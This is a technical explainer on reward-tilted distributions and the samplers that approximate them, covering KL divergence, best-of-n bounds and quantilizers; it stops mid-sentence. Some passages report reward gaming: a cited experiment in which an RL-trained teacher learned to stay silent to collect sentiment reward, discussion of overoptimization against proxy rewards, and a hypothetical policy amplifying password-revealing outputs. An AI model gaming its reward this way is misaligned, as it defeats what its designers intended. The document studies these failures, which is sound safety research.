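# Reward-tilted distributions and the samplers that approximate them: best-of-n, rejection sampling, guided decoding, beam search and reinforcement learning

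## The target distribution and why it is hard to sample from

A reward-tilted distribution takes the probability that a generative model assigns to each possible output, multiplies it by the exponential of a score for that output, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Machine learning researchers treat it as the ideal behind many methods for steering language models toward text that people prefer, code that passes its tests or correct answers. In practice, most of these methods produce a different distribution. To show how far off they are, this section describes the target, the quantity it optimizes and why it is hard to sample from directly.

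### Models, rewards and KL divergence

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a complete output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the model defines a distribution over complete outputs. The reference model is the model before any steering, and π_ref is its distribution. This distribution depends on the prompt, but the formulas below omit the prompt because they apply to one prompt at a time.

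A reward r(y) is a number assigned to each complete output y. It may come from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, from a test suite that returns 0 or 1, or from a classifier's log-probability that a text is inoffensive. An unfinished output, such as half a proof, has no reward yet, which causes most of the difficulty of sampling.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new distribution μ has moved from the reference model:

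KL(μ‖π_ref) = Σ_y μ(y) · log( μ(y) / π_ref(y) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if μ ever produces an output that the reference model never would. If μ always returns one answer that the reference model gives one time in a thousand, the divergence is log 1000, about 6.9 nats. It is finite because the average is taken over μ's outputs, which exclude the answers that make up the other 99.9% of the reference model's probability. With the arguments reversed, the average would include those answers and the divergence would be infinite.

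### The tilt and the problem it solves

The tilted distribution with weight λ is

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y))

The normalizing constant Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The nominal weight is the λ that a designer sets, regardless of the distribution that results. For any two outputs a and b, tilting multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(λ(r(a) − r(b))). Adding a constant to every reward therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, and tilting cannot produce an output that had zero probability before. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value such as λ = 5 is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the reward.

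This formula is the answer to an optimization problem. A designer wants high reward but does not want the model to drift without limit, and so looks for the distribution μ that maximizes

J(μ) = E_μ[r] − β · KL(μ‖π_ref)

where E_μ[r] is the average reward under μ, and β = 1/λ is the price, in reward, of one nat of departure. (Papers use the letter β for either quantity, so a "large β" can mean strong or weak steering.) Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a proof of a few lines. Put both terms under one average:

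J(μ) = β · Σ_y μ(y) · log( π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)) / μ(y) )

The numerator inside the logarithm is Z(λ) · π_λ(y), by the definition of the tilt. Substituting it gives

J(μ) = β log Z(λ) − β · KL(μ‖π_λ)

The first term does not depend on μ. The second is never positive and is zero only when μ equals π_λ, so the tilt is the unique maximizer.

The last line also shows that any distribution μ falls short of the best attainable J by exactly β · KL(μ‖π_λ), a divergence from the tilt rather than from the reference model. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that doing well on this objective and sampling approximately from the tilt are the same task. The argument is not specific to text, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to whole trajectories of an agent acting over many steps.

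### Conditioning on an outcome, or turning a dial

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the tilt as an update on evidence. Take the reference model as the prior. Let O be a desired outcome, for instance that a text is inoffensive, and let r(y) be the log-probability of O given y. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / P(O)

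which is the tilt with λ = 1 and Z = P(O). The steered model writes what the reference model would have written, given that the text turned out inoffensive. Hard constraints fit the same picture. If a dialogue system must never curse, the update removes every output that contains a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others untouched.

On this reading, λ = 1 is the correct setting, and other values miscount the evidence. Setting λ = 3, for example, treats one verdict of "inoffensive" as three independent verdicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same effect in terms of the penalty, where a strong penalty gives a modest update. The reading also depends on r being a log-likelihood. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the derivation needs rewards that are never positive. Subtracting a large enough constant makes any bounded reward meet this requirement,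 but for a score learned from human comparisons, there may be no real event whose probability is exp(r). In that case the Bayesian reading is only an analogy, and no value of λ is uniquely correct.

The other way to read λ is as a setting that moves the tilt from imitation toward reward maximization. At λ = 0 the tilt is the reference model, which is pure imitation. Raising λ never lowers the expected reward, because the derivative of the expected reward with respect to λ is the variance of the reward under the tilt. If the reward is bounded, the tilt becomes the reward-maximizing policy as λ goes to infinity. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses this limit to define optimal behavior. The limiting policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and tied outputs keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

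The effect of a given λ depends on the reference model. For a reward of 0 or 1, let p be the reference model's chance of success. The tilted distribution's chance of success is then p·e^λ / (1 − p + p·e^λ), so λ adds directly to the log-odds. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) derives this formula in the β notation. If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, tilting raises its success rate to 23% at λ = 1, 69% at λ = 3 and 94% at λ = 5. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, λ = 5 raises the rate to only 13%.

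Korbak and colleagues argue that maximizing reward alone is a flawed objective even when the reward is perfect, because the model collapses onto its single best output and no one wants a language model that writes only one thing. They concede that in translation or summarization a user may care only about the best answer, but add that the full distribution still helps there, for example in measuring the model's uncertainty. According to Matrenok and colleagues, some recent training methods nonetheless drop the KL penalty to allow larger shifts from the reference model, which also gives up any non-degenerate optimum.

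Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the target distribution from generating samples that match it, and this distinction is the part of the Bayesian account that matters most for comparing samplers. A steered model can go wrong because the reward fails to capture what people want or because the procedure misses the distribution that the reward defines, and fixing one problem does not fix the other.

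### Why no one samples from it exactly

The definition of the tilt contains a sum over all outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens, that sum has about 10^470 terms. Some algorithms avoid computing Z, so its size alone does not settle the matter. The harder obstacle appears when one tries to write from the tilt in the way a language model normally writes, one token after another. The next-token probabilities have to be

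π_λ(a | text so far) ∝ π_ref(a | text so far) · V(text so far, then a)

where V, the value function, is the average of exp(λ r) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the text. Each candidate token needs its own average over exponentially many endings. With exact values of V in hand the problem would disappear: *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) puts the cost at linear in the length of the output. But evaluating V is typically intractable itself, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out.

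Adjusting each next-token probability separately can produce a distribution far from the target. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows this for the tilt whose reward is the model's own log-probability. At λ = 1, that tilt squares the probability of each complete output and rescales. A simpler method squares each next-token probability instead. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, token a has a single possible ending, and token b has a thousand equally likely ones. The simpler method picks each token half the time. Under the true target, a has weight (1/2)², or 1/4, while b has a thousand endings of weight (1/2000)² each, or 1/4000 in total. The target therefore favors a by a thousand to one, a ratio that can't be calculated from the probabilities of a and b alone. The paper proves that, in general, the error depends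 on how spread out the endings after each token are.

Complexity theory implies that no efficient algorithm removes the problem in general. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, construct a model that writes m fair coin flips and reads them as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the model stops right after the flips; otherwise it adds one more token before stopping. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, but the probability p that the model stops right after the flips is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Computing p exactly is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

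The theorem concerns conditioning, but it carries over to the tilt. If the reward is 1 for stopping at once and 0 otherwise, then Z(λ) = 1 − p + p·e^λ, where p is the base model's probability of stopping at once. Knowing Z exactly at a single positive λ is therefore enough to solve for p. Sampling is also hard when λ is large enough. At λ = m log 2, if the formula has a solution, a sample from the tilted distribution gives one at least half the time, so a fast sampler would provide a fast method for solving arbitrary logical formulas.

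These are worst-case results, and real prompts are not built to encode logic puzzles. The difficulty also depends on the weight. Tilting can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(λ × the range of the reward). When that factor is small, drawing from the reference model and discarding some of the draws takes little compute. Some constraints are easy at any strength. Fixing the opening words, as Pachet and Roy note, only means starting generation from them. The difficult cases are high weights and properties that can be checked only at the end of a text, such as a correct final answer or a line of exactly twelve syllables.

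To study the target itself, researchers usually shrink the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaces the model with a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt and reweights the pool by the exponential of the reward. Averages and divergences can then be computed exactly over the pool. However, the reweighted distribution's KL divergence from the original, equally weighted pool cannot exceed log 8,192, or about 9 nats, and when the reward is weighted heavily, the result depends on only a few responses.

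Practical systems rely on five families of procedure:

- Best-of-n draws n complete outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward.
- Rejection sampling draws complete outputs one at a time and accepts each with a probability that grows with its reward.
- Guided decoding changes the probabilities at each step of generation, using an estimate of how well each partial output will turn out.
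- Beam search and its relatives keep several partial outputs going, score them along the way and drop the weak ones.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so that ordinary sampling afterwards comes closer to the tilt.

### A running example: reward as percentile

To compare these procedures, we need a case where the tilt has a simple formula, and the usual choice is to replace each output's reward with its rank. Let u(y) be the probability that a fresh draw from the reference model scores no higher than y. An output that beats 99% of the reference model's outputs has u = 0.99. If ties are negligible, u is uniformly distributed on [0,1] under the reference model, whatever the prompt and the original reward. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use this set-up in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* and consider the loss of generality small. The set-up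 breaks down for a 0/1 reward, where almost all outputs tie, and for prompts with only a few plausible answers.

With u as the reward, the normalizing constant is the integral of e^(λu) from 0 to 1, which is (e^λ − 1)/λ. The tilt then has the density

λ·e^(λu) / (e^λ − 1) for u between 0 and 1

and its mean is

e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ

The mean is also a win rate, the probability that an output from the tilted distribution scores higher than a new one from the reference model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the same expression by finding the policy with the highest win rate at each level of KL divergence.

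| Weight λ | Mean percentile | Share of outputs in the reference model's top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 86% |

For large λ, the mean is close to 1 − 1/λ, so halving its distance from 1 requires doubling λ.

Using percentile ranks instead of raw rewards changes the target distribution, which limits what the example can show. Outputs at the 98th and 99.9th percentiles may have very different raw rewards. A tilt on the raw reward would then separate them sharply, while the percentile tilt at λ = 10 changes their relative odds by only about 20%. Ranking does make the normalizing constant the same for every prompt, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this property in training. Knowing the constant does not make high-ranking outputs easier to find. Because the percentile tilt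 reweights an output only according to its percentile, the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the reference model over all possible texts equals the one-dimensional KL divergence of the density above from the uniform density.

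## Measuring how much optimization a sampler applies

A sampler is any procedure that returns outputs, and two samplers count as the same here if their outputs have the same distribution μ. Four numbers describe how far μ has moved from the reference model: its KL divergence from that model, the reward it reaches, the largest factor by which it raises any output's probability, and the weight of the tilt that would reach the same reward. These measures often conflict, and none of them measures the distance between μ and the tilted distribution the designer meant to sample.

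### Four measures of departure

KL divergence from the reference model is the usual measure of how much optimization a sampler applies. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it this way and gives the example of a sampler that draws from the reference model until an output lands in some chosen set. That sampler's KL divergence is minus the log of the set's probability under the reference model, so keeping only the top 1% of outputs gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. The divergence for a whole output is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so a small figure per token can add up to a large total. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 10 nats.

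Expected reward under μ, or mean percentile in the running example, measures the result of applying those nats of optimization. Mroueh (2024) proves an upper limit on the gain in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*. If the reference model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no sampler can raise expected reward by more than σ√(2·KL). At 1.40 nats the limit is about 1.7σ. This bound fails for heavy-tailed reward errors. A sampler can also use many nats without raising reward, by changing wording in ways that don't affect it.

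Maximum amplification is the largest ratio of new to old probability:

M(μ) = max_y μ(y) / π_ref(y)

A set of outputs with reference probability ε can have probability at most M·ε under μ. KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it never exceeds log M, but M can be very large even when the KL is small. For a tilt on a reward with range R, M is at most e^(λR), which is about 148 at λR = 5 and 163,000 at λR = 12. Many reward models have no fixed range because, as Mroueh points out, they end in a linear layer whose output can be any real number.

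Amplification also has to be measured over complete outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues note that if a target at most doubles the probability of each next token, it can make some complete output of H tokens 2^H times as likely.

The equivalent weight of a sampler is the λ whose exact tilt has the same expected reward. If the reward varies, expected reward rises with λ, so only one λ matches a sampler whose expected reward is below the maximum. The equivalent weight converts a setting such as "n = 10" into the units of λ, but it depends only on the sampler's expected reward.

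### Distance from the target

The proof that the tilt maximizes the KL-regularized objective J also gives the exact cost of missing it:

J(π_λ) − J(μ) = β · KL(μ‖π_λ)

The left-hand side is the sampler's regret. In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) base their measure of sampling performance on this identity, writing β for λ. They observe that the factor multiplying the divergence gives the regret the units of reward.

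For a fixed target, then, KL from the reference model and expected reward together determine the regret. High reward alone doesn't make it small, since a sampler can reach more reward than the target does and pay too much KL for it. The identity also gives a meaning to the nats that a sampler spends beyond what its reward required. At the equivalent weight, μ and the tilt have equal expected reward, so the reward terms in J cancel and the identity reduces to

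KL(μ‖π_λ) = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(π_λ‖π_ref)

The excess KL over the equivalent tilt is exactly the distance to that tilt.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh explain that KL(μ‖π_λ) penalizes a sampler for returning outputs that the target rarely produces, while KL(π_λ‖μ) penalizes it for missing outputs that the target does produce. A sampler that always returns the same good answer has finite regret, but its KL(π_λ‖μ) is infinite.

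Small regret rules out serious gaps in coverage if the probability ratios are bounded. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for samplers whose log ratio to the reference model stays within λR. Under that condition, the target's average amplification relative to the sampler exceeds 1 by at most a constant times KL(μ‖π_λ). The constant is roughly e^(2λR), or 22,000 at λR = 5, so the bound is useful only when the regret is already tiny.

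### Equal KL, unequal samplers

Suppose that messages revealing a password have a total probability of one in a million under the reference model. Best-of-10 can return such a message only if at least one of its ten draws reveals a password, so the probability is at most ten in a million, even if the reward ranks these messages above everything else. By the same argument, best-of-n increases the probability of any output by at most a factor of n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that its KL divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10.

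Now let an arbitrary policy spend the same 1.40 nats on raising the class to probability p. The cheapest way is to multiply every output in the class by one factor and every output outside it by another, because any further reshuffling adds to the divergence. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the KL divergence depends only on the two totals:

p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) = 1.40

Since log(1/ε) = 13.82 and log(1 − ε) is practically zero, this becomes

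13.82 p = 1.40 + h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Dropping h gives a first estimate of p = 0.10. At p = 0.10, h is 0.325, which raises the estimate to 0.125. At p = 0.125, h is 0.377, which raises it to 0.129, where it converges. The policy therefore reveals a password about 13% of the time, roughly 13,000 times as often as best-of-10 can.

This policy is itself an exact tilt, with weight λ = 11.9 and a reward of 1 on the class and 0 elsewhere. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a closely related failure, in which a surrogate reward overrates rare bad outputs by a margin γ. The surrogate's mean squared error on samples from the reference model is proportional to the probability of those outputs, so the surrogate looks well calibrated. With γ = 1 and λ = 11.9, the tilt still raises the probability of a one-in-a-million class to the same 13%.

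The table compares four samplers in the percentile example, each with a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the reference model. The last row assumes that the rare class ranks at the top. In the final column, the intended target is the λ = 5 tilt.

| Sampler | Mean percentile | Maximum amplification | Equivalent weight | KL from the λ = 5 tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt, λ ≈ 11 | 0.91 | 11 | 11 | 0.24 |
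| Best-of-10 | 0.91 | 10 | 11 | 0.24 |
| Random draw from the top 24.6% | 0.88 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| One-in-a-million class raised to 13% | 0.56 | 129,000 | 0.8 | 1.96 |

The last sampler hardly optimizes when measured by equivalent weight, but its maximum amplification is over ten thousand times that of the others. The unmodified reference model lies 0.88 nats from the λ = 5 tilt, which makes it closer to the target than this sampler is. The sampler could have reached its mean percentile with 0.03 nats, and the other 1.38 nats came only from concentrating on one rare class.

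Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, favor KL over other distances partly because it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they were unlikely to begin with. This holds in the limit, and an output with zero reference probability stays impossible at any finite KL. But by the two-outcome equation, a designer relying on KL alone must allow no more than 0.006 nats to keep a one-in-a-million class of outputs below 1 in 1,000. Matching best-of-10's ceiling of 1 in 100,000 requires a limit of 0.000014 nats, a hundred-thousandth of best-of-10's own KL.

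Total variation, half the summed absolute change in probability, is a worse measure. By this measure, best-of-10 is a larger departure (0.70) than the password policy (0.13). Cohen and colleagues prove that if a designer constrains only total variation, an optimizer raises the probability of only the reward-maximizing actions. If the reward is flawed, these may be actions the designer should want to avoid.

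Their experiment shows that a policy can change its behavior greatly within a modest KL limit. They trained a language model to play a teacher in a chat, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and capped the KL divergence over the whole 256-token episode at 10 or 20 nats. Under the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. After a few silent turns the reference model also predicts more silence, so most of the divergence comes from the start of the episode. When they lengthened the chat without raising the total cap, the divergence per token fell, but silence became more frequent under the 20-nat cap and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat one. For this reason, they advise practitioners to consider the total KL divergence.

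KL divergences of this size occur in practice. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. At that n, best-of-n can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million class of outputs to at most 6%, while an arbitrary policy with 10 nats can raise it to 76%.

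Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, optimized against a proxy reward with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and found that the true reward followed a different functional form in KL for each. Both methods can be plotted against KL on one scale, but equal KL doesn't imply equal risk of overoptimization.

### Amplification and reward errors

Amplification also magnifies errors in the reward. Let δ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy reward on outputs from the reference model, and let C be the average amplification, the mean of μ(y)/π_ref(y) under μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average error under μ is at most δ√C. Best-of-10 without ties and the password policy both have a KL divergence of 1.40 nats from the reference model, but their bounds are very different. For best-of-10, C is 100/19, or about 5.3, so the average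 error is at most 2.3δ. For the password policy, C is about 16,700, and the bound is 129δ.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by this average, meaning how well the reference model's samples represent the outputs that a better policy would favor. They show that dependence on it is unavoidable. For any procedure and any attainable C of at least 16, they construct a true reward and a proxy with error δ for which some policy with coverage at most C outperforms the procedure by at least δ√C/4. This is a worst-case result, and they concede that mean squared error may not be the tightest description of how real reward models fail. It does explain why KL is a poor summary here, because the average of a ratio responds far more strongly to rare, huge values than the average of its logarithm does.

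### Quantilizers: capping amplification by design

If amplification is the danger, a designer can limit it directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this in a 2016 workshop paper. Her abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), motivates the work with an agent tasked with winning money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Her alternative to a maximizer, the quantilizer, ranks outputs by reward and draws at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. Every output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible.

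The cap yields a guarantee about costs that nobody wrote down. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be any hidden cost, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ_y Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ_y π_ref(y) c(y) = E_ref[c] / q

With q = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of the reference model for any cost function. Best-of-10 has the same guarantee because it also makes each output at most ten times as likely as it is under the reference model.

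*When to use quantilization* restates two further results of Taylor's. First, no sampler can have a better guarantee than its maximum amplification allows, because an adversary could place all the cost on the output the sampler amplifies most. Second, the quantilizer reaches the highest expected reward of any sampler with amplification at most 1/q. It gives the best outputs as much probability as the cap permits, moving down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1.

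The tilt gives the highest mean reward for a given KL divergence, and the quantilizer gives the highest for a given maximum amplification. In the percentile example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 reaches a mean percentile of 0.95 and best-of-10 reaches 0.91, though both amplify any output at most tenfold. The exact tilt that reaches 0.95 has λ = 20. Its KL divergence is 2.00 nats, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer, but it amplifies the top outputs twentyfold.

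The guarantee's usefulness depends on how safe the reference model is. A tenfold increase in expected harm may be tolerable if the reference model's expected harm is negligible, but may not be if the model has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are never beneficial. *When to use quantilization* considers two other cases: if hidden losses have a known limit and hidden gains do not, maximizing the reward may be the better choice, and if both are unlimited, only plain imitation of the reference model has any guarantee.

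Repeated use also weakens the cap. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that chooses two successive actions together increases the probability of any pair of actions at most 8-fold. If it chooses each action separately, it can increase a pair's probability 64-fold, and a harm that depends on both actions can grow by the same factor.

### The units of the weight

The nominal weight is the least informative of these quantities about a sampler until someone fixes the scale of the reward, because the penalty strength "can be absorbed into r", as Korbak and colleagues remark. KL divergence, mean percentile and maximum amplification do not depend on the reward's units. The equivalent weight, like the nominal weight, does depend on them, so it can be used to compare samplers only when they use the same reward.

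If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the tilt shifts the mean by λσ² and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference model is λ²σ²/2 nats. With λ = 1, a σ of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 nats and a mean percentile of 0.64, while a σ of 3 gives 4.5 nats and 0.98. One reward model can easily have both spreads on different prompts, so a single λ can change the answers to some prompts far more than others.

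Dividing the reward by its standard deviation on each prompt removes the units, but the effect of a given λ still depends on the shape of the reward distribution. For normal rewards, λ = 1 on the standardized scale always gives a KL divergence of half a nat from the reference model. A 0/1 reward that the reference model earns once in a thousand tries has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so standardization widens the gap between failure and success from 1 to 31.6, and λ = 1 multiplies the odds of success by e^31.6. The tilted model then succeeds practically every time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 6.9 nats.

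A designer can also fix the KL divergence and solve for the weight λ. Mroueh notes that a tilt again gives the highest expected reward within a KL budget, with λ set so that the divergence equals the budget. But his budget is an average over prompts, and the same λ applies to every prompt, so most of the divergence still comes from the prompts on which the reward varies most.

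## Best-of-n and the log n bound

Best-of-n has one setting, the number of draws n, and uses the reward only to rank those draws, so rescaling the reward or applying any other increasing function to it leaves the result unchanged. The distribution of the returned output has an exact formula, and its KL divergence from the reference model has a simple upper bound, which several papers mistook for the exact value.

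### The distribution of the returned output

For an output y, let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Suppose that no two outputs share a reward. The draws are independent, so all n of them score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n. Best-of-n returns y when no draw beats y and at least one draw is y itself. Its probability of doing so, B_n(y), is therefore

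B_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Beirami and colleagues prove this formula and illustrate their results with a model that has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. With n = 4, the worst answer falls from 30% to 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. The best rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The middle answer rises from 60% to 65%, because the worst answer loses more probability than the best gains.

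If several draws tie for the top reward, best-of-n may keep the earliest or pick one at random. Under either rule, F^n − (F⁻)^n is the probability of returning some output with that reward, and outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

### The divergence when there are no ties

If each output is very unlikely and rewards never tie, F(y) is in effect the percentile u of the running example, uniform on [0,1] under the reference model. The difference of n-th powers then becomes a derivative, and best-of-n has the density n·u^(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same density for continuous rewards on general output spaces. The KL divergence is the average of the log of this density under best-of-n itself:

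KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

The average of log u is the integral of n·u^(n−1)·log u from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. This gives the result that *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) derives in the same way:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL divergence (nats) | log n | Mean percentile | Share in the reference model's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
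| 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.30 | 0.909 | 65% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.61 | 0.990 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 | 0.999 | practically 100% |

The divergence of best-of-n is almost one nat below log n. Log n is a natural first guess, as OpenAI remarks, because taking the best of n draws resembles drawing from the top 1/n of the distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1/n does exactly that, and its divergence is exactly log n. Best-of-n has a lower divergence because it sometimes returns an output from outside the top 1/n. With n = 10, this happens 35% of the time, when all ten draws miss the top tenth.

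Since n is a whole number, the smallest nonzero KL divergence from the reference model under best-of-n is 0.19 nats, at n = 2. A designer who wants a smaller divergence can return the best-of-n output only some of the time and an ordinary sample from the reference model otherwise.

### From equality to upper bound

By 2020, researchers who trained summarization models on human feedback were using log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. The formula was convenient because it requires only n, whereas measuring the divergence directly would require the probability of each returned output under best-of-n, and therefore the output's exact percentile.

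OpenAI's 2022 post paired the formula with an equally efficient way to estimate true reward. Suppose an evaluator has N outputs, ranked by proxy reward from worst (1) to best (N). The evaluator considers every subset of size n instead of running best-of-n many times. The output ranked k has the highest proxy reward in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the estimate weights its true reward by that fraction. The same N outputs give an estimate for every n up to N, and the formula gives the KL divergence for each n, so one batch is enough to plot true reward against KL divergence.

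Beirami and colleagues list six papers that state the formula as an equality, including OpenAI's post. The post does say that the formula is exact when the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. A language model never meets this condition, because each text it can produce has positive probability. In a paper released in 2024 and published at ICML in 2025, Beirami and colleagues proved that for such models the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence.

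Their counterexample is a fair coin. The model outputs heads or tails with equal probability, and heads has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips are tails, which has probability 2^(−n). The divergence is therefore

KL = log 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats. It cannot go higher, because even a sampler that always returned heads would only double the probability of heads.

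| n | Formula (nats) | True divergence for the coin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.685 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.693 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.693 |

We can see the source of the error by laying the outputs along the line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward, giving each an interval as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference model is then equivalent to picking a uniform random point and returning the output whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the output for the rightmost. The KL divergence of the rightmost point's distribution from the uniform distribution is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. But all the points in an interval give the same output, and by the data processing inequality, merging points in this way can never increase a KL divergence. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the divergence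 between the output distributions.

The same argument gives the size of the error, which is the divergence between the distribution of the rightmost point's position within its interval and the uniform distribution on that interval, averaged over the outputs that best-of-n returns. For the coin at n = 1,000, the rightmost point almost always lies in the heads interval, very close to 1. The formula includes 5.2 nats for the point's position within the interval, although that position doesn't affect the output.

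The formula can overstate the KL divergence but never understate it. Beirami and colleagues point out that the true curve of reward against KL for best-of-n is therefore at least as good as the one in published plots that rely on the formula.

### When the formula is accurate

Near the top of the ranking, the density n·u^(n−1) changes by a factor of e over a distance of about 1/n. If an output's interval is much shorter than that, the density is nearly flat across it, and merging its points loses almost nothing. The interval's length is the output's reference probability, so the formula is accurate when n times the reference probability of the returned output is much less than 1.

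Beirami and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between the formula and the true divergence:

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) · Σ_y π_ref(y)²

The sum is the probability that two draws from the reference model coincide, so the right-hand side is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The actual gap is usually much smaller. With 100 equally likely outputs and n = 10, the bound is 1.8 nats, which is more than the formula's value, while the actual gap is about 0.0004 nats. With the same 100 outputs, the gap is 0.04 nats at n = 100 and 1.3 nats at n = 1,000.

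If the single best output has probability ε, best-of-n returns it almost every time once n is large enough, so the divergence levels off at log(1/ε) while the formula keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap grows at least as fast as log(nε), up to terms that are small compared with log n.

For long, open-ended text, duplicates are not a practical concern. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of 2^(−200), and no feasible n comes near the point where the formula fails. Tied rewards, however, can make the formula fail at much smaller n. Beirami and colleagues assume that each output has its own reward, which is not true when a test suite returns only 0 or 1. The relevant probability is then that of the whole tied group. If 10% of a model's programs pass the tests, best-of-100 returns a passing program practically every time, and its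 true divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. At n = 1,000, the true divergence is still 2.30 nats, but the formula gives 5.91. Checking the draws for duplicates would not reveal the error, because all the programs may be distinct.

A general ceiling of this kind follows from a result in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). The paper softens best-of-n by choosing among the draws at random with weights exp(λr), and proves that the divergence of this procedure never exceeds that of the tilt with the same λ. As λ grows, the softened procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n and the tilt becomes the reference model restricted to top-scoring outputs. The divergence of best-of-n is therefore at most log(1/p), where p is the reference model's chance of a top score. The smaller of this ceiling and the formula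 is a valid bound with or without ties.

### Estimating the divergence from the output's probability

When some outputs are common, an evaluator can do better than the formula by using the probability that the model assigned to the returned output. Beirami and colleagues propose the estimator

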